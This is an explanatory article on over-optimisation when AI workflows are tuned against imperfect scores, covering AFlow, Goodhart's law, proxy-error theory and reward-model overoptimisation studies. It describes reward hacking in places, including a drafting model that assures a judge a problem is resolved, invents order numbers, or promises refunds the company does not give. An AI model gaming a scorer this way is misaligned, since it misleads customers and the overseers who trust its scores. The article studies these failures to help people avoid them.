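# Over-optimisation and stopping rules when AI workflows are improved against an imperfect score

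## What does an optimisation loop for a workflow do, and what does it measure?

Workflow optimisation automatically improves the prompts, program steps, tools and model calls that an AI system uses to do a task. Together, these are called a workflow. A system that answers questions about a company's sales might use one call to a language model to turn the question into a database query, a program step to run the query, and a second model call to phrase the answer. Engineers can tune a workflow by hand, but this is slow, so researchers have built loops to do it instead. In each round of the loop, a language model proposes a change, a program scores the changed workflow on some test items, and the loop keeps the change if the score rises. The survey *From Static Templates to Dynamic Runtime Graphs* (Yue, Bhandari and colleagues, 2026) counted 39 papers that directly optimise the design of such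 workflows.

The score is rarely what people want. A company wants next month's customers to get good answers, but the loop has only the results on a few dozen or a few hundred stored examples. The loop can therefore keep raising the score while the real work stops improving or gets worse, or it can stop while real improvements are still possible. Whoever sets the stopping point has to weigh these two risks, usually with little more than the imperfect score as a guide.

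### AFlow, round by round

AFlow is an early system of this kind, and later designers have copied much of it. Zhang, Xiang and colleagues (*AFLOW*, 2024) built it for tasks where a program can grade each answer with a number, and tested it on six public benchmarks in mathematics, programming and question answering.

AFlow first splits the benchmark's problems at random, 20% for validation and 80% for testing. It then runs a blank workflow, a single model call without a prompt, five times on the validation problems and keeps only those whose scores varied a lot between runs. These form the selection set, the problems whose results determine which changes the loop keeps. The 80% serve as a held-out set, meaning problems that play no part in choosing or guiding changes and so give a fair estimate of real performance. (The paper's appendix labels the 80% "training", but the algorithm printed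 there doesn't use them.) The variance filter saves money, but it also removes problems that the blank workflow always solves, so the loop's score doesn't fall if a later edit breaks some of them.

In each round, the loop edits an earlier workflow, called the parent. In the 2024 experiments, the language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet made the edits. The editing model's input includes the parent's code, a record of earlier edits to that parent and whether each one helped, and logs that show the workflow's answers beside the expected ones. The model replies with a single change, which may be a new component, such as a step that generates several answers and picks one, or new wording for a prompt.

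AFlow runs the edited workflow five times over the selection set and averages the scores. If the average beats the best so far, the edited workflow becomes the incumbent, the version new candidates must beat. Otherwise the incumbent stays, and the loop records the failed edit for the editor to consult later. Scoring accounts for much of the work. On the MATH benchmark, Zhang and colleagues used 617 problems, about 123 of them for validation. Without the variance filter, scoring each validation problem five times would take about 600 workflow runs per round, or about 12,000 over twenty rounds.

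The next parent need not be the incumbent. AFlow is a variant of Monte Carlo tree search, a method that grows a tree of options and spends more effort on the promising branches, and it draws the parent at random from the three best workflows so far (the main text adds the initial workflow to the draw). With *n* workflows in the draw, workflow *i* has the probability

```
P(i) = λ · (1/n) + (1 − λ) · exp(α(s_i − s_max)) / Σ_j exp(α(s_j − s_max))
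```

where s_i is its score and s_max the highest score. The first term gives every workflow the same chance, the second favours high scorers, and λ sets the mix. The main text has λ = 0.2 and α = 0.4; the appendix has the two values the other way round. The difference is not trivial. For three workflows with scores of 90, 85 and 80 points, the main text's values give the best one a 76% chance of becoming the next parent, and the appendix's values give it 53%.

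The loop runs for at most 20 rounds. It stops earlier if the three best workflows stay unchanged for five rounds, though the main text describes this condition as no improvement in their average score. Once three workflows exist, the two conditions differ only when scores tie, because otherwise a new workflow enters the top three by outscoring one already there, which raises the average.

Many edits fail. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the editor in round 5 added a review step that changed finished answers without further reasoning, and accuracy fell. In round 14 it tried rephrasing the problems but focused too much on the word "discount", and accuracy fell again. The finished workflows still averaged 80.3 points on held-out problems across the six benchmarks, compared with 72.8 for a single direct call to the same model, GPT-4o-mini.

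Yuan, Zhou and colleagues (2026) took the editing part of their system in *BayesFlow* largely from AFlow. This part draws a parent from the top three workflows and asks for one consequential edit. They call the 1:4 split between validation and test problems standard. But they score each workflow once instead of five times, so each round takes less computation and gives a noisier score.

### The goal, the score and the two rules

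What AFlow has in common with its many relatives is a single step. As Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, describe it, each system comes up with an edit, tries it on a limited number of tasks, and adopts it only when its score beats that of the current version. In the simplest version the loop computes, over the *n* items of the selection set,

```
measured gain = (1/n) · Σ [ score of candidate on item i − score of incumbent on item i ]
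```

and accepts the candidate if the result is above zero. The true gain is the same difference taken over all the work the system will ever face, which nobody can compute.

The designer of an optimisation loop can choose four things separately, though accounts of such loops tend to blur them. The true objective is what the people running the loop want, and it is usually impractical or impossible to measure every round. The proxy is the measurable score that the loop optimises instead. The acceptance rule determines whether a candidate workflow replaces the current one, and the stopping rule determines whether the loop runs another round. As an example of the blurring, Zhang and colleagues define the optimal workflow as the one that maximises the evaluation function, so their definition does not distinguish the true objective from the proxy.

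Suppose a retailer has a workflow for answering customer emails. One model call sorts each email by topic, a tool looks up the order, and a second call drafts a reply. The retailer runs an optimisation loop to improve this workflow.

| | AFlow on a benchmark | The retailer's email workflow |
|---|---|---|
| True objective | Presumably, correct answers to new problems of the same kind | Customers' problems solved, truthfully and within company policy |
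| Proxy | Average score over five runs on the selection set | Number of draft replies that a judge model passes as resolving the problem |
| Selection set | High-variance problems from the validation 20% | 50 past emails |
| Held-out set | The other 80% of problems | 200 other past emails; staff grade the replies once, at the end |
| Incumbent | Best-scoring workflow so far | The version of prompts and steps currently kept |
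| Acceptance rule | Replace the incumbent if the average is higher | Replace it if the judge passes more of the 50 replies |
| Stopping rule | 20 rounds, or five with the top three unchanged | 20 rounds, or five without a new incumbent |

Suppose the incumbent passes on 36 of the 50 emails and a candidate passes on 38. The retailer's rule accepts the candidate. A more cautious rule that requires a margin of four emails would reject it, and switching to that rule would change only the acceptance rule. Now suppose the judge wrongly passes replies that promise refunds the company does not give. A stricter margin does not fix this fault in the proxy, since a candidate that promises everyone a refund may win by ten emails. A longer run does not fix it either, because it only gives the editor more chances to find the refund trick.

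The retailer could have picked a different proxy. Yue and colleagues sort the signals that guide workflow optimisation into task metrics, verifiers such as unit tests, preferences, and feedback drawn from the record of a run. In practice four kinds of score come up again and again:

- Accuracy on a small set of items leaves out every kind of case that the set happens not to contain, and with few items luck can move the score as much as a real improvement does.
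- A test suite, common for code, leaves out any behaviour for which nobody wrote a test.
- A model acting as judge leaves out whatever it cannot check from the text in front of it, such as whether the refund ever arrived.
- The agent's own verdict that it has finished the job leaves out the mistakes it failed to notice while making them.

A faulty program can pass even a check as simple as "the program runs without an error". When a generated workflow crashes, the BayesFlow system asks its model for a repair, and Yuan and colleagues added an instruction not to use the programming construct that catches errors and carries on. Without that instruction, the model could stop the crash and leave the fault in place. In *JudgeFlow* (2026), a judging step between scoring and editing supplies diagnostic information for the next edit, so a judge's mistakes there would affect what the loop tries as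 well as what it keeps.

### Goodhart's law

Economists call the trouble with proxies Goodhart's law. In Charles Goodhart's wording, "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse once pressure is placed upon it ...". Goodhart, then an adviser at the Bank of England, gave a paper on British monetary policy at a conference in Sydney in July 1975. The Reserve Bank of Australia, which hosted the conference, identifies his paper in a bibliography as the first to refer to what became Goodhart's law.

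Central banks wanted to control inflation but could not set it directly, so each steered by a measure of the money supply, choosing the one with the steadiest past relationship to national income. By 1975 many of these relationships had broken down. In a first-person account, *Goodhart's law* (2018), Goodhart recalls that the breakdown seemed most extreme for the measures the banks had picked as targets. He describes the remark that became Goodhart's law as a "humorous, throwaway line" based on limited observation and no deeper analysis. Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, gives the example of wedding rings, whose sales may predict births a year or so later, although a government that restricts those sales will not reduce births.

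The popular version of Goodhart's law is shorter: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Central Banking's *Lifetime achievement*, a profile of Goodhart, traces it to the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern, who wrote in 1997 about audit in British universities. FORRT's *Goodhart's Law*, a glossary entry on research practice, notes that Strathern had examination results in mind. Keith Hoskin had used nearly the same words in 1996.

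The 1975 wording is the more useful of the two for workflow loops because it specifies what breaks, which is a statistical regularity. Here, the regularity is that workflows with higher scores also tend to do better work. That may well hold among workflows that people wrote without looking at the score, but the loop puts pressure on it by selecting on the score round after round. Goodhart's examples involve people who change their behaviour in response to a target, but in a loop the score and the goal can diverge without anyone gaming the score. The law is a reason to distrust the score late in a run, but it can't be used to predict how large the effect will be or when it will start.

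### Running too long and stopping too soon

A loop runs too long when it continues even though the expected gain in the true objective from further rounds is less than their cost. In the worst case, called over-optimisation, the expected gain is negative because the true objective falls while the proxy keeps rising. The opposite error, premature stopping, is ending the loop while the expected gain from further rounds still exceeds their cost.

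If the proxy were exact, running the loop too long would only waste money, because the loop would never replace the incumbent with something worse. With an imperfect proxy, every extra round is another chance to accept a harmful change that happens to score well, and harmful changes are common. Hu and Tang had small Qwen models rewrite their own instructions and scored every rewrite on 600 held-out items. The starting instruction was a single sentence, and on one task, sorting questions by type, 75 to 100% of the first rewrites improved on it. After the first rewrite, only 4 to 39% of proposals improved on their incumbent, depending on the setting. Using stronger models, still of modest size, to propose rewrites changed these figures little.

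AFlow's own runs found better workflows well after the first two rounds, which counts against stopping as early as such numbers might suggest. By the selection score, its best workflow for MBPP, a set of programming problems, appeared only in round 14. On GSM8K, the edits that Zhang and colleagues describe on the way to the best workflow came in rounds 2, 3, 8 and 10, and the search was still running in round 14, when the "discount" edit made things worse. A 10-round limit would have missed the best MBPP workflow, while a 14-round limit would have added four rounds on GSM8K without improving on round 10.

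These are single runs, but the problem is general. A fixed limit ignores how quickly a task yields improvements, so the same number can be too high for one task and too low for another. AFlow's five-round condition is meant to adapt the stopping point to the task. It is a patience rule, which ends a loop after a set number of rounds without improvement. Such a rule can stop a loop too early, since five failed edits in a row do not prove that the sixth would fail. It also measures improvement only in the proxy, so a loop whose score keeps rising slightly will never trigger it, whether or not the work itself is improving.

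## Why can a higher score mean worse work?

A high score may be partly luck, which alone does limited damage. Other causes can make the real work worse the longer a loop runs, and they need different remedies. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) describes four ways optimisation breaks the link between a goal and its proxy. The paper is about regulators who use a metric to guide their decisions, but its definitions also apply to a loop like the retailer's, where a judge model counts how many of 50 draft replies resolve the customer's problem.

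**Regressional** over-optimisation occurs because the proxy equals the goal plus some error, so selecting for a high proxy also selects for a high error. A candidate workflow that passes 38 emails when the incumbent passes 36 is probably both slightly better and slightly lucky. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this the most fundamental of the four types because it affects every inexact measure.

**Extremal.** Selection pushes the proxy to extreme values, where it may no longer track quality as it does in ordinary cases. Suppose the retailer's staff compared the judge with their own grades and found that workflows with more passes wrote better replies, but they only checked workflows that pass 30 to 40 of the 50 emails. The last few emails may come from customers who want something company policy forbids, and the surest way for a workflow to pass those is to promise it.

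In the **causal** case, someone acts on the system in a way that changes how proxy and goal are related. Good replies tend to quote the order number because the workflow has looked up the order. An edit that makes the drafting model always give an order number can raise the judge's score even when the lookup failed and the number is invented. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) use answer length as their example in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. If informative answers tend to be both long and good, a scorer may learn to reward length, and selection then produces longer answers that are no better. Gao et al. expect the causal case to look much like the regressional case in experiments, so a plot of scores may not be enough to distinguish them.

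In the **adversarial** case, another agent with its own goals exploits the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant mention the story, possibly a legend, of a bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed cobras. In a workflow, the other agent is a model. If the drafting model can see the judge's instructions and its training has disposed it to pass checks, it may add a line assuring the judge that the problem is resolved. Gao and colleagues did not expect this in their 2022 experiments because their models were too weak, and they warned against extrapolating their results to stronger ones.

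The first two mechanisms need only selection, while the causal one needs an intervention. A workflow loop involves both, since the acceptance rule selects and the editing model intervenes. Scoring on more test emails reduces the effect of luck on the score, but it doesn't fix a judge that gives credit for invented order numbers.

### Selecting on a noisy score

In the simplest case, the effect of luck can be calculated exactly. Let a candidate's proxy be P = U + E, where U is its true value and E is an error independent of U. Suppose both follow normal distributions (bell curves) centred on zero, with standard deviations s_U and s_E. Then

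```
expected U, given that P = p   =   p · s_U² / (s_U² + s_E²)
```

The fraction is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between candidates. If real differences and errors contribute equally to that variation, then on average half of the amount by which a high score exceeds the mean is luck.

Take 100 candidates with s_U = s_E = 1. Their proxies have a standard deviation of √2, or about 1.41, and the highest of 100 normal draws lies on average 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. The winner's proxy is therefore about 3.5 and its true value about 1.8. The same calculation for other pool sizes gives:

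| Candidates | Winner's proxy | Winner's true value | Best true value in the pool |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.2 | 1.1 | 1.5 |
| 100 | 3.5 | 1.8 | 2.5 |
| 1,000 | 4.6 | 2.3 | 3.2 |

The winner here is worth only about half its score, but it is still far better than a random pick, which is worth 0 on average. Adding candidates keeps improving the winner, though each tenfold increase adds less than the last.

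*Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) points to a Bayesian correction that avoids the disappointment by replacing each raw score with the expected true value given that score. If every candidate's error has the same spread, the correction shrinks all scores by the same factor and the same candidate wins. It can change the winner when some scores are noisier than others, for example because the loop tried some candidates on fewer emails.

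*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) extends the normal case to errors correlated with the true value. With covariance c between the two, the fraction becomes (s_U² + c) / (s_U² + s_E² + 2c). The numerator is the covariance between proxy and true value, so the fraction is negative only if the two were negatively correlated from the start. The true value therefore cannot rise and then fall when it and the error are jointly normal, and explaining that pattern requires a different kind of error.

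### Errors with heavy tails

Heavy-tailed errors are occasionally huge, while normally distributed errors almost never are. This is because the probability of a heavy-tailed error shrinks more slowly than any exponential curve as the error gets larger. Financial returns are a familiar example of heavy tails.

Suppose candidates' true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the score is exact except for a rare fault. The fault affects about one candidate in 1,000, regardless of quality, and adds between 10 and 1,000 points. With 10 candidates, the fault seldom occurs, and the top scorer's expected true value is 0.91. With 100, it is 0.94. With 1,000, the top scorer is usually a candidate with the fault, and its expected true value drops to 0.68. With 10,000, it is 0.50, the same as for a random pick.

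Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result about keeping only the candidates whose proxy exceeds a threshold, as that threshold rises without limit. Suppose the error is independent of the true value, meets a condition slightly stronger than being heavy-tailed, and has a sufficiently heavier tail than the true value. The expected true value of the remaining candidates then returns to the average of the whole pool. If instead the error's tail shrinks faster than any exponential and the true value has no upper limit, the expected true value grows without limit.

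El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied a case where true values are spread evenly between 0 and 1. If the score's error is exponentially distributed, selecting more strictly on the score raises the expected true value until it levels off. If the error follows a power law, which has a heavier tail, the expected true value rises and then drops sharply back to where it started.

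They also offer a rule of thumb for when selection becomes counterproductive. If proxy and goal have correlation ρ, keeping a smaller fraction of candidates than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be a mistake. For a correlation of 0.9, that fraction is about half. Safely picking the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. However, the rule depends on the tails of the distributions. In an example where the true value also had a power-law tail, selection became harmful only at about one candidate in four million, whereas the rule would have put that point near one in 256.

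If the score's error is independent of true value, selection can't push the expected true value below the pool's average, because a better candidate is at least as likely to clear the threshold as a worse one. But in a workflow loop the pool consists of edits to the current version, and in Hu and Tang's experiments most edits after the first failed to improve on it. A selected edit that is only as good as the average edit could therefore be worse than the version it replaces.

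It is unclear how often real scorers have heavy-tailed errors. A pass count out of 50 can't have them in the strict sense, because it has a maximum. Kwa and colleagues looked at reward models, which are trained to predict human ratings of text. One of these, Starling 7B, gave roughly normally distributed scores to 16,000 texts written by a chat model. A targeted search for inputs with extreme scores found only modest gains, though it covered a tiny part of the possible inputs. The scores of random strings were harder to interpret.

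### When the error depends on the quality

Gao and colleagues had seen real performance fall as they optimised against reward models, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Since these tails are light, Kwa and colleagues think the most likely explanation is that the errors are not independent.

They give a small example. True values are normal with a standard deviation of 1. The scorer is exact for candidates below −1 or above 1, but for the middling ones it adds a normal error with a standard deviation of 2. The error is zero on average at every level of quality. Even so, very high scores go mostly to middling candidates, since only they can get lucky. By direct calculation, candidates that score at least 1 have an average true value of about 0.74, while those that score at least 4 average only about 0.32. (Kwa and colleagues put the limit under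 ever stricter selection at 0. The calculation gives 1, the top of the middling band, but on either figure the gain is capped.)

Selection can do much more harm when the error depends on the true value. El-Mhamdi and Hoang construct an error that is zero on average and has the same variance at every level of true value, but whose tail is heaviest for the worst candidates. Stricter selection then lowers the expected true value without limit. In an example from Majka and El-Mhamdi, the true value falls towards its minimum, and it falls faster when the error's tail is lighter. Light tails are therefore reassuring only if the error is also independent of the true value.

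El-Mhamdi and Hoang also simulated a recommender system whose user gradually comes to prefer whatever they have been shown. The proxy underestimated this effect. Across 100,000 versions of the algorithm, the proxy and true value had a correlation of 0.8, which would satisfy many engineers. Yet the version with the highest proxy score had a true value of 986, while the highest available was 56,539. They present this as a suggestive toy example, and it shows that a good overall correlation is little evidence that the top scorer is good.

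### A shared budget

An unmeasured quality can also suffer because it competes with a measured one for resources. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a world with several valuable attributes and a limit on how much of everything is possible at once. The proxy score covers only some of the attributes.

Suppose the retailer's workflow can make ten model calls per email. It uses *a* calls to polish the reply, which the judge rewards, and *b* calls to check order records and company policy, which the judge can't see. Each extra call on either job helps less than the one before, so let the true value be √a + √b and the proxy score √a, with a + b = 10. The workflow starts at a = 2, and the loop moves calls from checking to polishing because that raises the score.

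| Calls on polishing (a) | Calls on checking (b) | Proxy | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

At first the loop improves the work, because the workflow was putting too little effort into polish. The true value peaks at a = 5, falls back to its starting level by a = 8, and ends well below it. None of this is due to chance, so scoring on 5,000 emails instead of 50 would give the same curve. A workflow that started at a = 6 would get worse from the first change.

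Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if optimisation converges, every attribute missing from the proxy ends at its minimum. This is because, as long as a missing attribute is above its minimum, the optimiser can reduce it to increase a measured one.

That alone doesn't make the outcome bad, but a further theorem gives conditions that guarantee a loss. Going far enough in any direction must lead to a state that is either undesirable or needs more resources than are available, and some attribute missing from the proxy must be able to fall low enough. Under these conditions, optimising any fixed, incomplete proxy eventually pushes the true value below any chosen level. Diminishing returns, as in the email example, make such losses more likely.

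We can easily find the turning point at a = 5 here only because we know the formula for the true value. Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that nobody can locate the breaking point in advance for general-purpose AI systems, and that a strong form of Goodhart's law is plausibly the default. They seem right about locating the breaking point whenever the true value can't be measured. Their claim about the default is less certain, because it depends on the shape of errors that few people have measured.

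### Is any proxy safe?

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) asked when improving a proxy can never reduce the true reward. They work in reinforcement learning, where a policy gives the probability of each action in each situation and a reward function assigns every policy an expected value. They call a proxy and a true reward hackable if the two functions rank some two policies in strictly opposite orders, and unhackable otherwise.

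One of their examples is a cleaning robot in a house with three rooms, each worth 1 to the owner when clean. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable because, although leaving out the kitchen can turn a real difference into a tie or a tie into a difference, it never makes a worse result score higher than a better one. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable because it scores a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen, which are worth twice as much.

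Their main theorem applies to environments with finitely many states and actions, and to any set of policies that contains some policy together with all the policies close to it (an open set). The set of all randomised policies is one example. On such a set, two reward functions form an unhackable pair only if they rank the policies in the same order or one of them gives every policy the same value. So a proxy that is useful and perfectly safe must agree with the true reward on every comparison. Considering only policies that are nearly optimal under the proxy does not remove the problem.

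For finite sets of policies, however, Skalse and colleagues show that a more interesting unhackable proxy always exists. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) adds a missing condition to that result. If each policy is represented as a point recording how often it is expected to take each action in each state, the points must not all lie on one line. If they do, any two reward functions that distinguish between the policies rank them either identically or in exactly reverse order.

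A workflow loop compares a finite number of candidates, so the impossibility result does not strictly apply to it. But the existence of some safe proxy doesn't make the retailer's pass count safe. A hackable proxy also need not cause trouble in practice, because a single reversed pair makes a proxy hackable, however small the loss and however unlikely the loop is to come across it. Skalse and colleagues acknowledge that their definition is conservative and leave open when a hackable proxy is safe under limited optimisation.

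### What exactly has gone wrong?

Saying that the proxy diverged from the goal does not fully explain a failed run. The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen has argued that simple metrics distort the values they stand for. Neth agrees in *Against Proxy Optimization* that something goes wrong in such cases, but objects that it is not clear what. A proxy leaves things out by definition, and people use proxies because the full value is too hard to measure. In the example with 100 candidates, the winner's proxy score was 1.8 above its true value, and choosing it was still the right decision. Anyone who blames the proxy therefore has to show that using it led to a bad outcome, and say what they are comparing that outcome with.

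Neth distinguishes two comparisons. Ideal loss is how far the result falls short of the best achievable true value, and actual loss is how far it falls short of the starting point. In the email example these are 1.31 and 1.08, so the retailer would have done better to leave the workflow alone. A result can also have a large ideal loss but no actual loss. In another of Neth's examples, the true value is happiness plus beauty, but the proxy measures only happiness. Optimising the proxy raises the true value from 4 to about 4.25, far short of the 6.64 or so it could have reached.

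This example also counts against Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition. It meets their condition that every direction eventually becomes infeasible or undesirable, but nothing gets worse, because beauty can't fall far enough. Neth also thinks the condition is too strong, because it excludes any measure of value with a worst possible level, and proxies can fail even when there is a limit to how bad things can get.

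Neth proposes a replacement condition called Actual Balance. It holds if some quality missing from the proxy is currently above its minimum, and every achievable state with that quality at its minimum is worse than the current one. Fully optimising the proxy drives missing qualities to their minimum, so if the condition holds, the result must be worse than the starting point. Checking the condition requires only ranking states from better to worse, without putting a number on their true value.

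Actual Balance is plausible for the retailer, because replies written without checking the order records would be worse than today's, however polished they were. But this is a judgement about the unmeasured quality that can't be derived from the theory. Neth also stresses that the result concerns the long run and gives no rate of decline. A loop that stops after 20 rounds may end while both the score and the true value are still rising.

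## How far can a score be pushed before real performance falls?

The theorems about proxies don't show how soon real performance starts to fall, so it has to be measured. This is expensive because it requires the true value of thousands of outputs. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton avoided the expense by using a large reward model instead of people to provide those values.

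### A model in place of people

The stand-in, or gold model, had 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network). Gao and colleagues used it to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained proxy models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90,000 of the labelled pairs. They then optimised a language model's answers against one proxy at a time and checked the results with the gold model.

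The experiments used two kinds of optimisation. In best-of-n sampling, the language model writes n answers to a prompt and the one the proxy scores highest is kept, without changing the model. Reinforcement learning changes the language model over many small training steps so that high-scoring answers become more likely.

To compare runs, they needed a measure of how hard each one had optimised. They used the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the optimised model's answers have moved from those of the original:

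```
KL = Σ π(y) · log( π(y) / π₀(y) )
```

Here π₀(y) is the probability that the original model gives answer y, π(y) is the probability after optimisation, and the sum runs over all answers. The logarithms are natural, so the unit is the nat. If 10% of the retailer's draft replies promised a refund before optimisation and 50% do so afterwards, that shift alone gives a KL divergence of 0.5 · log 5 + 0.5 · log(0.5/0.9), or about 0.51 nats. OpenAI's *Measuring Goodhart's law* shows that sampling until an answer falls in a chosen set gives a KL divergence of minus the logarithm of that set's probability under the original model. Accepting only the top 1% of answers therefore gives log 100, or about 4.6 nats.

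For best-of-n, researchers usually compute KL = log n − (n−1)/n. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that this formula gives only an upper bound on the true KL. The formula is accurate when the model rarely writes the same answer twice. If the model has two equally likely answers, the true KL never exceeds log 2, about 0.69, but the formula's value grows without limit as n increases.

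### Where the curves turn

Gao and colleagues set the original model's gold score to zero and wrote d for the square root of the KL divergence. Two simple formulas fitted the average gold score R:

```
best-of-n:                R(d) = d · (a − b·d)
reinforcement learning:   R(d) = d · (a − b·log d)
```

The constants a and b differ between the two methods and depend on the proxy. Roughly, a sets how fast real quality rises at first, and b sets how fast the proxy's faults eat into the gain. Each curve peaks where its slope is zero:

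```
best-of-n:                a − 2b·d = 0          so   d = a / (2b)
reinforcement learning:   a − b·log d − b = 0   so   d = exp(a/b − 1)
```

For best-of-n with the illustrative values a = 1 and b = 0.2, real performance peaks at d = 2.5, which corresponds to a KL divergence of 6.25 nats and an n of about 1,400.

| n | KL (nats) | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1.40 | 1.18 | 0.90 |
| 100 | 3.62 | 1.90 | 1.18 |
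| 1,407 | 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 |
| 10,000 | 8.21 | 2.87 | 1.22 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 1.16 |

The curve is very flat near its peak. A hundred samples give 94% of the best possible gain, and 60,000 still give 93%. The gain would not disappear until n reached about 200 billion, so with these values, overshooting the peak mostly wastes computation. The best n is also hard to estimate because it depends strongly on b. If b were 0.16 instead of 0.2, the best n would be about 47,000.

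Reinforcement learning can do more damage than best-of-n because it can move the model further from its starting point. OpenAI reported that in tasks such as summarisation, training typically reached about 10 nats before the true objective began to fall. Best-of-n needs about 60,000 samples per prompt to get that far, whereas training can keep running. Under the fitted formula, the whole gain is lost when d reaches e (about 2.7) times its value at the peak.

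Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula using data up to n = 1,000, and it still fitted when they ran the experiment up to n = 60,000. But the formula describes an average over many prompts, and results for single prompts can be erratic. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", the proxy's top-scoring answer was "A sponge" with 10 samples, a sentence about a tornado with 100, and one about a pothole with 30,000. The gold model scored the tornado answer much lower than the sponge. However, it scored the pothole answer above the sponge, the riddle's usual answer, so the gold model is also only a proxy for what people want. Gao and colleagues call this gap between the gold model's labels and human intent the main limitation of their work.

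### What moves the peak

Larger proxies allowed more optimisation. In the reinforcement learning runs, *a* hardly changed with proxy size while *b* shrank, so the peak came later and was higher. *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a result consistent with this. An 8-billion-parameter model learned to write programs with a judge model's verdicts as its reward, and real program tests measured its true performance. With a 4-billion-parameter judge, true performance peaked early and then declined while the judge's scores rose. With a 30-billion-parameter judge, true performance reached 0.869, close to the 0.884 from training on the tests themselves. There was only one run per judge.

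More training data for the proxy also helped. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were barely better than chance. Training on four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times didn't improve it.

The size of the model being optimised made little difference to where real performance peaked. A 6-billion-parameter model started out better than a 1.2-billion-parameter one and gained less, but both peaked at almost the same KL. The comparison included only these two sizes.

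A KL penalty, which subtracts points for moving away from the original model, did not help either. At any given distance from that model, the gold score was the same with or without the penalty, so the penalty acted like early stopping. Gao and colleagues warned that this result might depend on their training settings. Coste, Anwar and colleagues repeated the experiment with open models in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023). They found that a large enough penalty prevented the decline but significantly reduced performance. The two findings are compatible, since stopping well before the peak would also avoid the decline and give up some of the gain.

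Coste and colleagues had more success with five proxies trained from different random starting points. They ranked answers by the lowest of the five scores, or by the average minus a penalty for disagreement. With either method, real performance did not decline in best-of-n up to n = 12,500, even when a quarter of the training labels were wrong. With those noisy labels, ranking by a plain average of the five scores still led to over-optimisation.

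### How much optimisation the data can support

Gao and colleagues found no clean law for the effect of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one. They assume that the true quality of answers follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, and that each prompt makes a fraction p of all possible answers relevant. With M comparisons and a KL budget of K, the expected gain in true quality obeys

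```
gain  ≤  σ · √( 2 · min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )
```

The data limit depends on how many answers the comparisons cover. M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to a given prompt, and provide no information about the rest. On average, the best of m normal draws is at most σ√(2 log m) above the mean, so even perfect use of the data can't do much better. The KL budget imposes a limit of the same form, σ√(2K). Aouad and colleagues construct cases that come within a constant factor of the bound.

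They conclude that K should grow like log M. For best-of-n, K is roughly log n, so ten times as much data justifies between three and ten times as many samples. The range comes from the gap between their upper and lower bounds.

Optimising beyond this budget brings no further gain, but it does not necessarily do harm. Once K exceeds the data term, the bound goes flat. In this construction the proxy is the best possible estimate given the data, so optimising harder against it never lowers expected quality. Expected quality can fall only if the proxy makes worse estimates than the data allow, as trained networks do.

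Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model to label M pairs of answers, with M between 600 and 300,000, and trained proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on the labels. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 8,192 on 128 new prompts and recorded each proxy's highest gold score. For the smallest proxy, a straight line in √(log M) explained 99.2% of the variation in these peaks, compared with 80.3% for √M and 57.1% for M. The fit was slightly looser when random noise flipped a third of the labels.

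The returns to data therefore diminish very quickly, since 500 times as many comparisons raise √(log M) by only 40%. The exact form is less certain, because a line in plain log M explained 99.0% of the variation for the smallest proxy, which is statistically indistinguishable from the √(log M) fit. √(log M) did fit better for the two larger proxies with clean labels. Aouad and colleagues also added data by adding prompts, from 2 up to 1,000, so some of the benefit may come from variety rather than the number of comparisons. They fitted a law for the height of the peak but not for its position, which a stopping rule would need.

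### Robots that choose among actions

Khattar, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking...*, tested best-of-n on simulated robot tasks. At each decision, a vision-language-action model, which turns camera images and a written instruction into robot movements, proposed up to 75 short action sequences. A verifier predicted the result of each sequence, scored it for progress and safety, and passed the highest-scoring one to the robot. Khattar and colleagues added known errors to the verifier's predictions but left the simulated environment unchanged.

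They ran 60 cases ten times each. An episode counts as safely completed if the robot finishes the task without breaking a safety constraint.

| Selection | Safely completed | Episodes with a violation |
|---|---|---|
| None (n = 1) | 43.8% | 10.3% |
| n = 75, perfect verifier | 49.8% | 4.5% |
| n = 75, errors of about 10 cm in object positions | 44.5% | 9.8% |
| n = 75, simulated arm responds too weakly | 48.7% | 7.8% |
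| n = 75, simulated arm responds too strongly | 47.8% | 9.5% |

On average, selection with a faulty verifier did no harm. Safe completion across the three faulty verifiers was 47.0%, 3.2 points higher than with no selection, but this difference is only about 1.4 standard errors if the episodes are independent. The faults eliminated about half of the available improvement in completion and most of the improvement in safety.

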